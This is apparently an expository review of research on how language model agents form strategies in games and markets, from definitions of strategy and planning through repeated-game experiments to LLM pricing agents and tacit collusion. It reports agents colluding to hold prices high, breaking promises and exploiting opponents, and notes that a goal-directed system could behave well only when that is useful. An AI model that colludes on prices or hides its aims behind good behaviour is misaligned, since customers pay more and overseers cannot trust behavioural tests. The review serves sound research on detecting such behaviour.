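# Strategy formation by language model agents in shared environments: definitions, evidence and the risk of over-attributing planning

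## What strategy, planning and pattern completion mean for a language model agent

Strategy formation by language model agents is the process by which these agents come to follow a course of action that serves their objective over several steps but that nobody wrote into their instructions. A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the state of an environment, writes text, acts through tools or messages, and sees the results. The environment is often shared, meaning that one agent's results depend on what other agents or people do, as in a market, a negotiation or a board game. Researchers have observed agents in such settings keeping prices high, forming cartels, breaking promises and spreading shortcuts to one another.

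When a company starts a price war, joins a cartel or betrays a partner, people usually assume that someone planned it, and they are usually right. The assumption is less safe with a language model. Its training text includes many accounts of such behaviour, so it can produce a fitting next move simply because that move is common in them. A sentence in its instructions may also have suggested the move, or the model may have predicted what its rivals would do and chosen accordingly. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop the behaviour, because rewording a prompt may fix a misunderstanding, but an agent that is pursuing a goal can look for another way to reach it.

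### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. If the tokens so far are x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In the main phase of training, developers feed the network a very large amount of text and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text.

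A network with only this training continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many recent models also learn to write a reasoning trace, which is working text before the answer or action. This later training can instil habits. For example, a model rewarded many thousands of times for finishing tasks may continue with a task it should drop.

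The training objective determines which outputs score well, but not how the network computes them. It therefore doesn't show, as some people conclude, that a language model can only do pattern completion, which means producing the continuation that training makes likely in a given context without working out its consequences. A network that has to predict the next move in the record of a strong chess game would do better if it could work out where the moves lead. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network does anything like this.

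Engineers wrap a language model in ordinary code to turn its text into actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness and defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompt, processes the model's answer, calls external tools and keeps track of the state of the task.

Suppose someone uses an agent to sell second-hand bicycles on an online marketplace where several other agents also sell. Each morning the harness assembles a text containing the owner's instructions, yesterday's sales, the rivals' current prices, any messages, and a list of available tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to set a bicycle's price at 180 euros. The harness recognises the command, passes it to the marketplace, adds the marketplace's reply to the text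 and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished for the day or the harness stops it.

The model itself retains nothing between calls; van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as memory-less functions. Information usually carries over from one day to the next as text, either in the log of past events or in notes that the model has saved to a file and that the harness puts back into the prompt. If the bicycle agent follows one strategy for a month, that strategy may be a standing disposition in the weights, or it may be written in the notes, where a researcher can read and edit it. The model may also rebuild the strategy from the log every morning, in which case a small change in the log could make it disappear.

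### Strategy as a rule, a pattern and a plan

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, a strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Let a history h be the list of everything all players have done so far, and let Aᵢ(h) be the set of actions open to player i after h. A strategy for player i is a function sᵢ that assigns to every unfinished history h an action sᵢ(h) from Aᵢ(h).

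In game theory, a complete strategy specifies a player's choice even in situations that her own earlier choices rule out. *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a textbook from Bocconi University, gives an example in which Ann first decides whether to stay out or go in. If she goes in, she and Bob each pick B or S without seeing the other's choice. Ann's strategy has to specify both whether she goes in and what she would pick if she did, so she has four strategies. Two of them include a choice between B and S that she never gets to make because she stays out.

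Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the usual reading of a strategy as a plan of action does not fit how game theorists use the term. He endorsed the view that an equilibrium strategy (one that is a best reply to the other players' strategies) describes both the plan and the considerations that make it a good one. Ann's strategy specifies what she would do after going in because staying out makes sense only if going in would bring her less than 2, and that depends on what she and Bob would do next.

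The Bocconi textbook also distinguishes two meanings of "strategy". It can be a full description of how a player would behave given each thing the player might learn, or it can be the player's plan for what to do in each case. The two match only if the player would always carry out the plan. Language model agents can write one policy in their notes and follow another, so it is safer to reserve "strategy" for the rule an agent's behaviour follows, wherever that rule came from. Something can have a strategy in this sense without having a mind, as a lift does when it has a response to every combination of buttons that people may press.

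In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg objected that the usual definition of strategy encourages people to assume that every strategy they recognise afterwards was deliberately planned beforehand. He instead defined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". This let him study strategies that an organisation realised despite its intentions as well as those it had intended, and he applied the definition to the carmaker Volkswagenwerk from 1934 to 1974 and to the United States government in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973. His later book *Tracking Strategies* mostly follows organisations over three or four decades and examines how deliberate strategies interact with emergent ones, which take shape without a prior plan.

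A pattern of this sort is much easier to observe than a complete rule, but it establishes less. Logs contain only the situations that came up. If no rival cut its price in June, the bicycle agent's log for that month fits the rules "match every cut" and "ignore every cut" equally well, and telling them apart requires seeing how the agent responds when a rival does cut its price.

The philosopher Michael Bratman is interested in how having a plan affects the agent who has it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) noted that "plan" can mean an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, which is close to the game theorist's notion, but he used the word for a state of mind. On his theory, which Bratman (1987) developed into a book, intentions are elements of partial plans that the agent fills in as the time for action approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia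 of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains how intending differs from merely wanting. An intention controls conduct, the agent is disposed to keep it without reconsidering, and it serves as a starting point for reasoning about means. It also has to be consistent with the agent's other intentions and beliefs. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and to finish his paper today while knowing that he could not do both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

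Plans in this sense constrain later decisions. Bratman (2017) says in *Rational Planning Agency* that an agent with a prior plan has to work out how to carry it out, and rules out options that conflict with it. Someone who has decided to drive to Lyon on Friday has to find a car, and will turn down a Friday dinner in Paris without weighing it up from scratch.

Some philosophers reject the theory, holding that the supposed demands for consistency are a myth and that there are only ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. Others still want to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs about means. In one of his own arguments, Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible because it improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target through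 skill, he hits it intentionally. Yet he cannot have intended to hit it, because by symmetry he would also have had to intend to hit the second, and he knew he could not hit both. So even skilled effort towards an outcome does not establish that the agent had a plan that included it.

Behaviour can fit a strategy without being planned. Suppose a woman buys her morning coffee at the nearer of two cafés unless the queue reaches the door. Then she walks on to the farther one, and if that is full too, she goes without. Her behaviour fits a complete rule that responds to what other people do, and a year of receipts would show a clear pattern. But she never decided on this rule, and no commitment about tomorrow's coffee shapes her other choices. She just reacts to the queue each morning. A café owner who studied the receipts might still think she had a policy of dividing her custom between the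 two cafés.

In the sense that the experiments can test, an agent plans when it chooses an action because of a representation of the later states or actions that the action leads to. The representation must make a difference to the choice. This definition requires less persistence than Bratman's theory does, so a chess player who calculates afresh on every turn is planning, even if no decision made on one turn commits the player on the next.

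### Three questions for every case

For any agent that appears to have formed a strategy, there are three things to find out:

1. Is there a stable rule that responds to others?
2. Did the agent work the behaviour out here, or recall it from training text?
3. Does a representation of future consequences cause the action?

A player's average move frequencies are a poor guide to whether it follows a rule. In rock-paper-scissors against a random opponent, a player who copies the opponent's previous move and a player who picks at random will both play each move about a third of the time. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models read records of games between scripted players and identify each player's script from a list of candidates. Of the models' 282 wrong answers, 41.8% named a strategy whose proportions of rock, paper and scissors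 were within two percentage points of the correct ones. The records contained enough information to identify the scripts, since a standard statistical method identified every player correctly from the same list.

Models that recognised a rule did not always follow it either. Wang and colleagues also gave the models the true history and asked for only the next move. When GPT-5-mini had correctly identified the player, it gave the move the rule required 70% of the time, compared with 97.2% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Stronger models now exist, so these percentages will become outdated, and the models were imitating scripts, which is different from forming their own strategy. Researchers still cannot identify an agent's rule from an average price or an overall rate of cooperation. They have to examine how the agent responds to each of its opponent's moves, and preferably control those moves themselves.

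Recall is harder to identify because the training text contains so much game theory. A model that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move may be repeating tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy in the literature. One test is to change the payoffs so that tit-for-tat loses, or to use a game that nobody has written about. If the model still copies its opponent, recall becomes the more likely explanation, although poor arithmetic could produce much the same behavior. People also often combine recall with calculation. A chess player, for example, may play an opening from memory and start calculating on move twelve. If models collude to raise prices, customers pay just as much whether the models recalled the strategy or worked it out.

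Of these questions, whether foresight causes the action is the hardest to answer from moves alone. Economists sometimes grade strategic reasoning by levels. A level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. But *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that in many standard games, players at different levels choose the same action. If one action is best whatever the other side does, every player from level 1 upwards picks it, so the choice doesn't show how far ahead the player looked. The paper therefore constructs games in which different levels lead to different actions.

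Reasoning traces record the considerations an agent states just before choosing, but those considerations may not have produced the choice. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents kept private logs while playing repeated games. An agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet model explained its opening inaction as a way "to signal cooperation and test if we can establish a mutually beneficial pattern". Changes to the game that altered what agents did also altered what they wrote, in the direction theory would suggest. According to the paper, the logs do not reveal hidden mental states with certainty. A change in the game could affect both the writing and the choice without the writing affecting the choice. Testing whether the writing matters to the choice requires editing it and checking whether the choice changes.

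### Four explanations of the same behaviour

If the bicycle agent never undercuts its rivals, a cartel is only one possible explanation. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about standards of evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour by AI systems, lists four possible sources of the same surface behaviour: following ambiguous instructions, role play or story completion, a habit that training rewarded, and a genuine internal goal. The owner may have told the agent to "be a good member of the marketplace", which the model interpreted as ruling out price cuts. The prompt may cast the agent as a gentlemanly old dealer. Training may have rewarded agreeable conduct so often that the agent matches its rivals' prices by habit. Or the agent may have the goal of making a profit and expect that a cut would start a price war.

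These explanations make different predictions about what happens when somebody changes the set-up.

| Explanation | If the wording changes | If the payoffs change | If the opponents change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Stops once the instructions plainly allow undercutting | Little change while the instructions stay the same | Little change, unless the instructions mention rivals |
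| Role play | Varies with the character or genre, even for the same task | Follows what the character would do, whether or not it pays | Depends heavily on how the prompt describes the rivals |
| Habit rewarded in training | Mostly survives, as long as familiar cues remain | Persists where it no longer pays | Much the same towards all rivals, including those it does not suit |
| Pursuit of a goal | Survives any rewording that leaves the goal alone | Shifts towards whatever now serves the goal | Shifts when the rivals' replies change what serves the goal |

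Real cases will be less tidy than the rows. A model playing a shrewd trader will respond to payoffs because shrewd traders do, so a test must change the character as well as the payoffs to distinguish having a goal from performing one. The owner may also have supplied the goal, in which case the interesting part is how the agent pursues it. And failure to adapt proves little if the agent was incapable of adapting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this last point against purely behavioural tests in general, and adds that a system with different internal aims could behave well whenever that was useful to it.

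Their own experiment applies the method on a small scale. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through a grid of text symbols towards a goal square. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping start and goal, did not significantly change performance, so the agent was not relying on one familiar layout. Then they added a locked door and a key. When the door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key.

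Most of this behaviour suggests pursuit of the goal, since key collection fell from 100% to 17% once the key had no use. The remaining key collection looks more like a habit, though it could also come from the prompt, which explained what the symbols for key and door meant, and a reader might take that as a hint. In a third layout, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in a matched grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). So one agent, in one task, both pursued the goal and tended to collect keys that didn't help it reach the goal. The grid had no opponents, so the last column of the table remains untested.

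### What different kinds of evidence allow an author to claim

Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence, and each licenses a different sort of sentence.

Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular setting, according to a particular way of scoring. For the bicycle agent, the finding might be that it declined to undercut on nine days out of ten in 200 simulated markets. Tests of sycophancy, which measure how often a model agrees with a user's false belief, also provide behavioural evidence. Gupta and colleagues think such evidence can be enough to justify monitoring, further investigation, or a disclosure in the model's documentation.

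Functional evidence is about what the behaviour causes. The author has to show that the behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect in a setting that could plausibly occur in real use, and that the effect persists under reasonable changes of prompt, user and setting. If the effect is on people, the study normally needs human participants, and a second language model acting as judge is not enough. In the bicycle example, the author could then write that buyers pay more. This finding strengthens the case for restricting or regulating a system, but it does not imply that the agent meant to raise prices.

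Causal-mechanistic evidence is about why a behaviour happens, and it requires interventions and tests of alternative explanations. Gupta and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in chat models' internal activity that seemed to govern refusal of harmful requests. When they removed it, the refusals disappeared and the models' general abilities stayed near their earlier level. The cause can also lie outside the network, in a training signal, a sentence in the prompt or a feature of the harness. Behaviour that keeps tracking one objective when experimenters change the incentives also counts as evidence of this kind. Gupta and colleagues would treat claims about intentions or mechanisms as unsupported without such evidence.

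According to Gupta and colleagues, the evidence an author needs depends on the claim, and no level is a prerequisite for another, so the levels are not steps on a ladder from behaviour up to mechanism. Someone who deletes "be a good member of the marketplace" and sees undercutting begin has causal evidence about that sentence, but may not know whether buyers were worse off. A competition authority that measures the buyers' losses has functional evidence, even if it doesn't know what caused them.

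An intervention also gives causal evidence only about what it changes. Deleting the sentence showed that the wording mattered. Whether the model foresaw a price war is a separate causal claim, and testing it requires intervening on either the lines of the reasoning trace that predict the rivals' replies or the internal activity that represents the prediction.

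## Small games where the best reply can be calculated

In a small matrix game, two players each pick from a short list of moves, and a table gives the points for every combination. Once a researcher fixes how the opponent plays, anyone can calculate the best reply by hand and compare it with what the agent did. In most shared environments, nobody can say what an agent's best move was. For example, a seller who holds her price might have earned more by cutting it, but researchers can't tell from a log of what happened.

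Such games also help researchers locate an agent's mistake. To reply well, an agent must predict what the other player will do, work out what each of its own moves would then earn, and choose accordingly. An agent that defects on a cooperative partner may have misjudged the partner, miscalculated the payoffs, or identified the right move but made a different one. A researcher can tell the agent how its opponent thinks, so that only the calculation and the choice can go wrong, or ask the agent for a prediction and check whether its move fits.

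### The prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain end

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When the game is played once, defecting is better whatever the other player does, because it earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

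Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one, and that the opponent uses permanent retaliation, also called grim trigger: it cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

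δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose players score 3 points each when both cooperate and 1 each when both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator scores 5. The opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a player who always cooperates will average 30 points in total, and one who always defects will average 14. If the chance is 30%, defecting averages 5.4 points and cooperating 4.3. No opponent can punish defection more harshly than by defecting forever, so when the chance of another round is below 50%, cooperating in every round is not the best reply to any strategy.

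When δ is above 0.5, the best reply depends on the opponent. Against tit-for-tat, an agent can defect, cooperate while the other player copies that defection, and defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if δ is at least two thirds. An agent that calculates its best reply should therefore change its play as δ falls, at a point that depends on which opponent it thinks it faces, while an agent that merely recalls tit-for-tat may keep playing the same way.

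### Changing the numbers and keeping the words neutral

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, ran a version of this test. Their prompt never named the game and called the moves L and R. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times, rather than watching it play matches. The answers show the model's whole rule, at least for a memory of one round, including how it responds to betrayal, which never happens in a match where both players cooperate throughout.

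They then told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of stopping after each round. In a separate control, they said there would be only one round.

| Model | Rule when the prompt says only "several rounds" | As the stopping chance rises | Cooperation in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cooperates unless the other player alone defected last time | No change | 0 of 50 |
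| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Usually opens with cooperation, always continues it, rarely forgives | Cooperates less in the first round | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | Permanent retaliation | Forgiveness after mutual defection goes up and down | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | Like Claude's, but undecided after it alone defected | Cooperates less after any defection of its own | 0 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cooperates, and sometimes forgives a betrayal | Permanent retaliation at every value | 50 of 50 |

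GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less when the game was more likely to end, as theory predicts. When GPT-5 alone had defected in the previous round, it returned to cooperating in 43 of 50 trials if the chance of the game ending was 1%, and in 9 of 50 if it was 50%. Llama always cooperated in single-round games, where a player trying to maximize its points would defect whatever it believed about the other player.

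Claude is harder to judge. The highest stopping chance in the experiment puts δ at 0.5, where cooperation and defection earn the same against an opponent that retaliates permanently, so an agent that expected such an opponent had no reason to change. Claude also went from full cooperation to none when there was only one round. It could have been calculating from a pessimistic belief that its opponent would retaliate permanently, or following one habit for repeated games and another for single ones.

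The payoff experiment supports the habit explanation. Pal and colleagues set mutual cooperation at 10 points, lone cooperation at 0, lone defection at 10 + x and mutual defection at x. By the same algebra, cooperation is worthwhile only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least x/10. At x = 9 that means a 90% chance, or ten rounds on average, which is more than "several" usually suggests. Claude kept the same rule for every x from 0 to 9. The other models became less cooperative as x rose, though not smoothly. Llama forgave a betrayal in 5 of 50 trials at x = 5 and in 22 of 50 at x = 8, where forgiving meant giving up more points.

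When the models played each other for exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, where defecting is best whatever a player expects the other to do. Pal and colleagues fault all five models for not reasoning backwards from the end and defecting earlier. That criticism seems too harsh for GPT-5, because its partners cooperated until somebody defected. The best reply to such partners is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, as GPT-5 did.

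Wording affected the models' play at least as much as the numbers did. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switch to defecting almost always, although the original prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points. The addition should not change the play of an agent that is already maximising its points. Constant defection also scores poorly in a long game, because a model earns 1 point per round instead of 3 once its partner retaliates. Adding "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally. The models seem to have taken these sentences as descriptions of a character, as we would expect if they were role-playing.

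Models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, may do better. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varied the discount factor, which plays the same role in the calculation as δ, in a game where agents decide whether to donate to one another. As the factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, most models cooperated more, especially reasoning models. Each setting had only five runs.

### What a playing style shows

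Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 1,224 ten-round games with moves labelled F and J. When a scripted player in the prisoner's dilemma defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

Continuing to defect was GPT-4's most profitable choice, because the scripted player went on cooperating regardless, though it also looks like a grudge. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance what the player would do, it defected from the first round. When they said instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round 3. Its moves fit two explanations. The added sentence may have changed its belief about the other player, or it may have led GPT-4 to follow the many stories in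 which people forgive accidents.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, drew a stronger conclusion from the models' playing styles. They ran seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma in which models from OpenAI, Google and, in one tournament, Anthropic played against each other and ten classic programs such as tit-for-tat. After each phase, successful players increased in number and unsuccessful ones were eliminated. The models wrote a rationale for each of their nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this sharply lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to cooperate again after an opponent defected.

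Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that these "strategic fingerprints" are evidence against memorisation. The models could not have learned from any text which strategy would win, because the tournaments included random players, uncertain endings and other language models. They conclude that the reasoning in the rationales was integral to the decisions.

A distinctive style of play does not show that a model is reasoning. Tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation also produce distinctive patterns, and each can be written in a few lines of code that involve no reasoning. Two models trained on different data could easily acquire different habits. A style that persists when conditions change is, if anything, a sign of habit, and Gemini's tendency to adapt is better evidence of calculation. One tournament had a 75% chance of stopping after each round, which puts δ at 0.25, well below the threshold, so this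 design tested a condition that the later study by Pal and colleagues did not. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so their results only weakly support claims about which players survive.

The novelty of the tournaments also doesn't rule out the use of remembered strategies. The game and its payoffs were the standard textbook ones, and a player can apply a remembered rule without knowing whether it will win.

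The rationales mention the horizon and the opponent's record, which are the right things to consider, but a rationale can sound sensible and still lead to the wrong move. In one example, Gemini faced a version of tit-for-tat that leaves one defection in ten unpunished. Its rationale cited the 25% chance of the game ending and included the line "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term", and it defected. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperation is the better reply to that program. Gemini was not told which program it was facing, so the mistake may have come from a wrong belief about its opponent.

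### Testing beliefs and replies separately

In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) told eight models how many levels deep their opponent would reason (level-0, level-1 and so on) and checked whether each model's move was the best reply to such an opponent. The models therefore did not have to estimate the opponent's depth themselves. Most could find the best reply at considerable depth, and reasoning models did so more reliably.

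One of the games tested was the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average. If the range is 0 to 100 and the fraction is two thirds, a level-0 player picks 50, a level-1 player 33 and a level-2 player 22, with higher levels picking numbers closer to zero. Failures in this game mostly came from arithmetic. Accepting answers within 10% of the correct number often improved the results considerably, because those models had the right belief and method but did not multiply accurately enough.

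Because the beauty contest is famous, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also invented a game with no story, intended to rule out imitation from memory. One player chooses a row from A to F, the other chooses a column from K to P, and a table of irregular numbers determines the points.

The game rules out recall of the answer fairly well. The best rows against opponents at levels 0 to 5 are C, B, D, E, F and A, respectively. Because all six differ, a model that always chose the row with the largest number, or remembered the solution to another game, would get at most a few right. A model that gets all six right is almost certainly calculating them.

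The prompt explains the levels and then instructs the model to reason through them in order, so the game does not test whether a model would think of calculating this way itself. Success shows that the model can apply a method it has just read to numbers it has not seen. This is more than pattern completion in the narrow sense, but it is not enough to support the paper's claim that strategic reasoning emerges from language modelling alone. The table also gives both players the same points in every cell, so their interests never conflict.

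In the beauty contest, when the researchers let the models choose how many levels to reason, most stopped at level 3 or 4, although o3-mini typically went to level 9. The prompt again described the levels. Some models went further and then stepped back, explaining that "most people use 1–2 levels". In another version, OpenAI's o3 stopped at level 2 against humans but followed the chain to its end against other language models. Stopping early is sensible if the opponents stop early, and a model that always played the theoretical solution would lose to ordinary people. But economists have been publishing results on how ordinary people play this game since the 1990s, so a model could easily be recalling what people do, even if it calculates its reply.

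Simpler rules replaced recursive reasoning when the recursion had no natural end. In the money request game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20 again. In equilibrium, players randomise over 15 to 20, choosing 15 and 16 most often, each a quarter of the time.

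Several models identified these numbers as part of the equilibrium, and some named the equilibrium in their traces. They then kept choosing only one or two of the numbers, often the lowest or highest. One model's output described 15 as the natural choice because it was the bottom of the range. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, hardly changed this. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli call such shortcuts emergent heuristics and treat them as new rules that models invent. It is hard to say whether they are new, since people also gravitate to the ends of a range. An opponent can exploit these shortcuts, for example by asking for 14 against a player who reliably asks for 15, which earns the opponent 34.

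### Missing an opponent who only copies

A model can correctly predict its partner's move and still not act on that prediction. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which two players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. People who play it repeatedly tend to alternate between the two events. GPT-4 could predict that a scripted partner would alternate, but did not coordinate by alternating too. Coordination improved when the prompt asked for a prediction before the move. GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so before this change it could not write down a prediction and use it to choose its move.

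More room to reason does not always help. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model playing the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 70% chance of another round. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, asked it which of five types of opponent it was facing and what it would do, and measured the probabilities of its answers.

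Reasoning helped the model against a player who always cooperated. It identified the opponent 2% of the time before reasoning and 88% afterwards, and its probability of defecting, the best move, rose from 0.27 to 0.83. Against tit-for-tat, it identified the opponent about half the time both before and after reasoning, and its probability of choosing the best move fell from 0.71 to 0.35. At δ = 0.7, the best move against tit-for-tat is cooperation, which is worth 10 points from the start of a game, compared with 9.8 for alternating and 7.3 for constant defection.

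Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation against almost every opponent, which happens to be right against tit-for-tat. Reasoning pushed it towards defection against almost every opponent, which is wrong against tit-for-tat but right against most of the others. It would therefore be wrong to say that the model understood tit-for-tat and then reasoned its way out of cooperating. A good move is weak evidence that the model has identified its opponent correctly. Against a random opponent, it named the type correctly only 26% of the time but still gave the best move a probability of 0.87.

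Still, the traces contain real reversals. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with the wrong identification, the right one had appeared earlier in the round. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent copies the model's previous move or always defects. But the model could have distinguished the two by cooperating once, giving up one point.

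Stronger models do better at these games. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models and people play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, some of which reacted to the player's last move. The best models won more often than people did and beat more complicated programs. The researchers then used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The program fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate model of its opponent than the one fitted to humans. They caution that a program can predict moves well without matching the process that produced them.

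### Strategies written as code

Researchers can also ask a model for its whole strategy at once. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, had GPT-4o describe in words how it would play 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and then turn the description into a Python program. They were partly responding to earlier work by Fan and colleagues, in which models choosing move by move failed to detect when an opponent was mirroring their moves. Many of GPT-4o's programs included routines for detecting simple patterns in the opponent's play.

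Such a program is a strategy in the full game-theoretic sense, and anyone can read it or test how it responds to a betrayal before it is used with a real partner.

The prompt specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Neutral programs played almost exactly like cooperative ones. Against an aggressive program, another aggressive one averaged 1.81 points per round and a cooperative one 1.55, so users who expected aggression had a reason to choose it themselves. When the prompting included an extra step in which GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive program averaged 2.20 and the cooperative one 2.53, which made cooperation the better reply to aggression.

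In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 9,216 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for three group games. In one game, players either keep a point or put it into a pot that is doubled and shared equally. With four players, each program sees only how many of the other three contributed in the previous round, so seven rounds allow 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 histories. The researchers ran every program on all of these histories.

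The aim again came from the prompt, which asked for either a selfish or a collective attitude, but the models wrote different programs for the same attitude. On average, Gemini's collective programs came closest to contributing only if all three other players had just done so, while Claude's and GPT-5.4 Mini's were closer to contributing if at least one had. Claude's collective programs contributed in 68% of cases and its selfish ones in 8%, compared with 39% and 14% for Gemini.

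Reading an agent's code shows what rule it follows, which is much harder to infer from its moves. The code doesn't show where the rule came from, since a model can copy tit-for-tat from a textbook just as easily when writing a program as when playing directly. The program also doesn't plan while it runs, so if the model considered consequences, it did so while writing the code. These limits may matter less to someone deciding whether to deploy the agent than being able to test it first. In groups made up entirely of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs, almost all the programs defected in every round, and a developer could discover this before any user was involved.

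## Pricing agents that keep prices high without communicating

A seller in a market can choose from many prices and is not told in advance what each would earn. It must learn from its own sales how customers respond to its price, while its rivals keep changing theirs. Sellers may all charge more than they would under competition because they agreed to, which is illegal in many countries. They may also do so without communicating, because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Economists call this second case tacit collusion. A price is supracompetitive if it is higher than the one rivals would charge if each chose its best reply to the others in a single round.

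In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language model agents reach such prices without being told to collude. They ran the main experiment with GPT-4 around the start of 2024 and have extended the paper since, most recently in August 2026.

Earlier research had mostly used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of numbers, one for each price it could charge in each situation, where the situation is usually the pair of prices from the last round. Each number estimates the total profit that will follow. When the program charges price p in situation s, earns π and lands in situation s′, it updates the entry:

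Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here α sets how fast the program learns, δ sets how much later profit counts, and the maximum is taken over the prices p′ it could charge next. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that two such programs can learn to hold prices above the competitive level, and to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices and then raising them again over several rounds. These programs were not trained on text, so they cannot have recalled the strategy from a textbook. They also don't plan in the sense used here, because they choose each price only by looking up the highest number in a row of the table. But they need long and costly training, which led people to doubt that firms would use them. A language model can start setting prices immediately, and its training text presumably includes a lot about price wars.

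### A market with two sellers

In the main experiment, two firms each sell one product for 300 rounds. They set their prices simultaneously, and a formula called logit demand divides the potential customers among the first firm, the second firm and buying nothing. With the values that Fish and colleagues chose, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

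units. The 2 is the quality of each product, the 100 is a scale, and the 1 at the end stands for the customers who buy nothing. The 0.25 measures differentiation, meaning how far customers care about which of the two products they get. If it were much smaller, a tiny price difference would send nearly everyone to the cheaper firm. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

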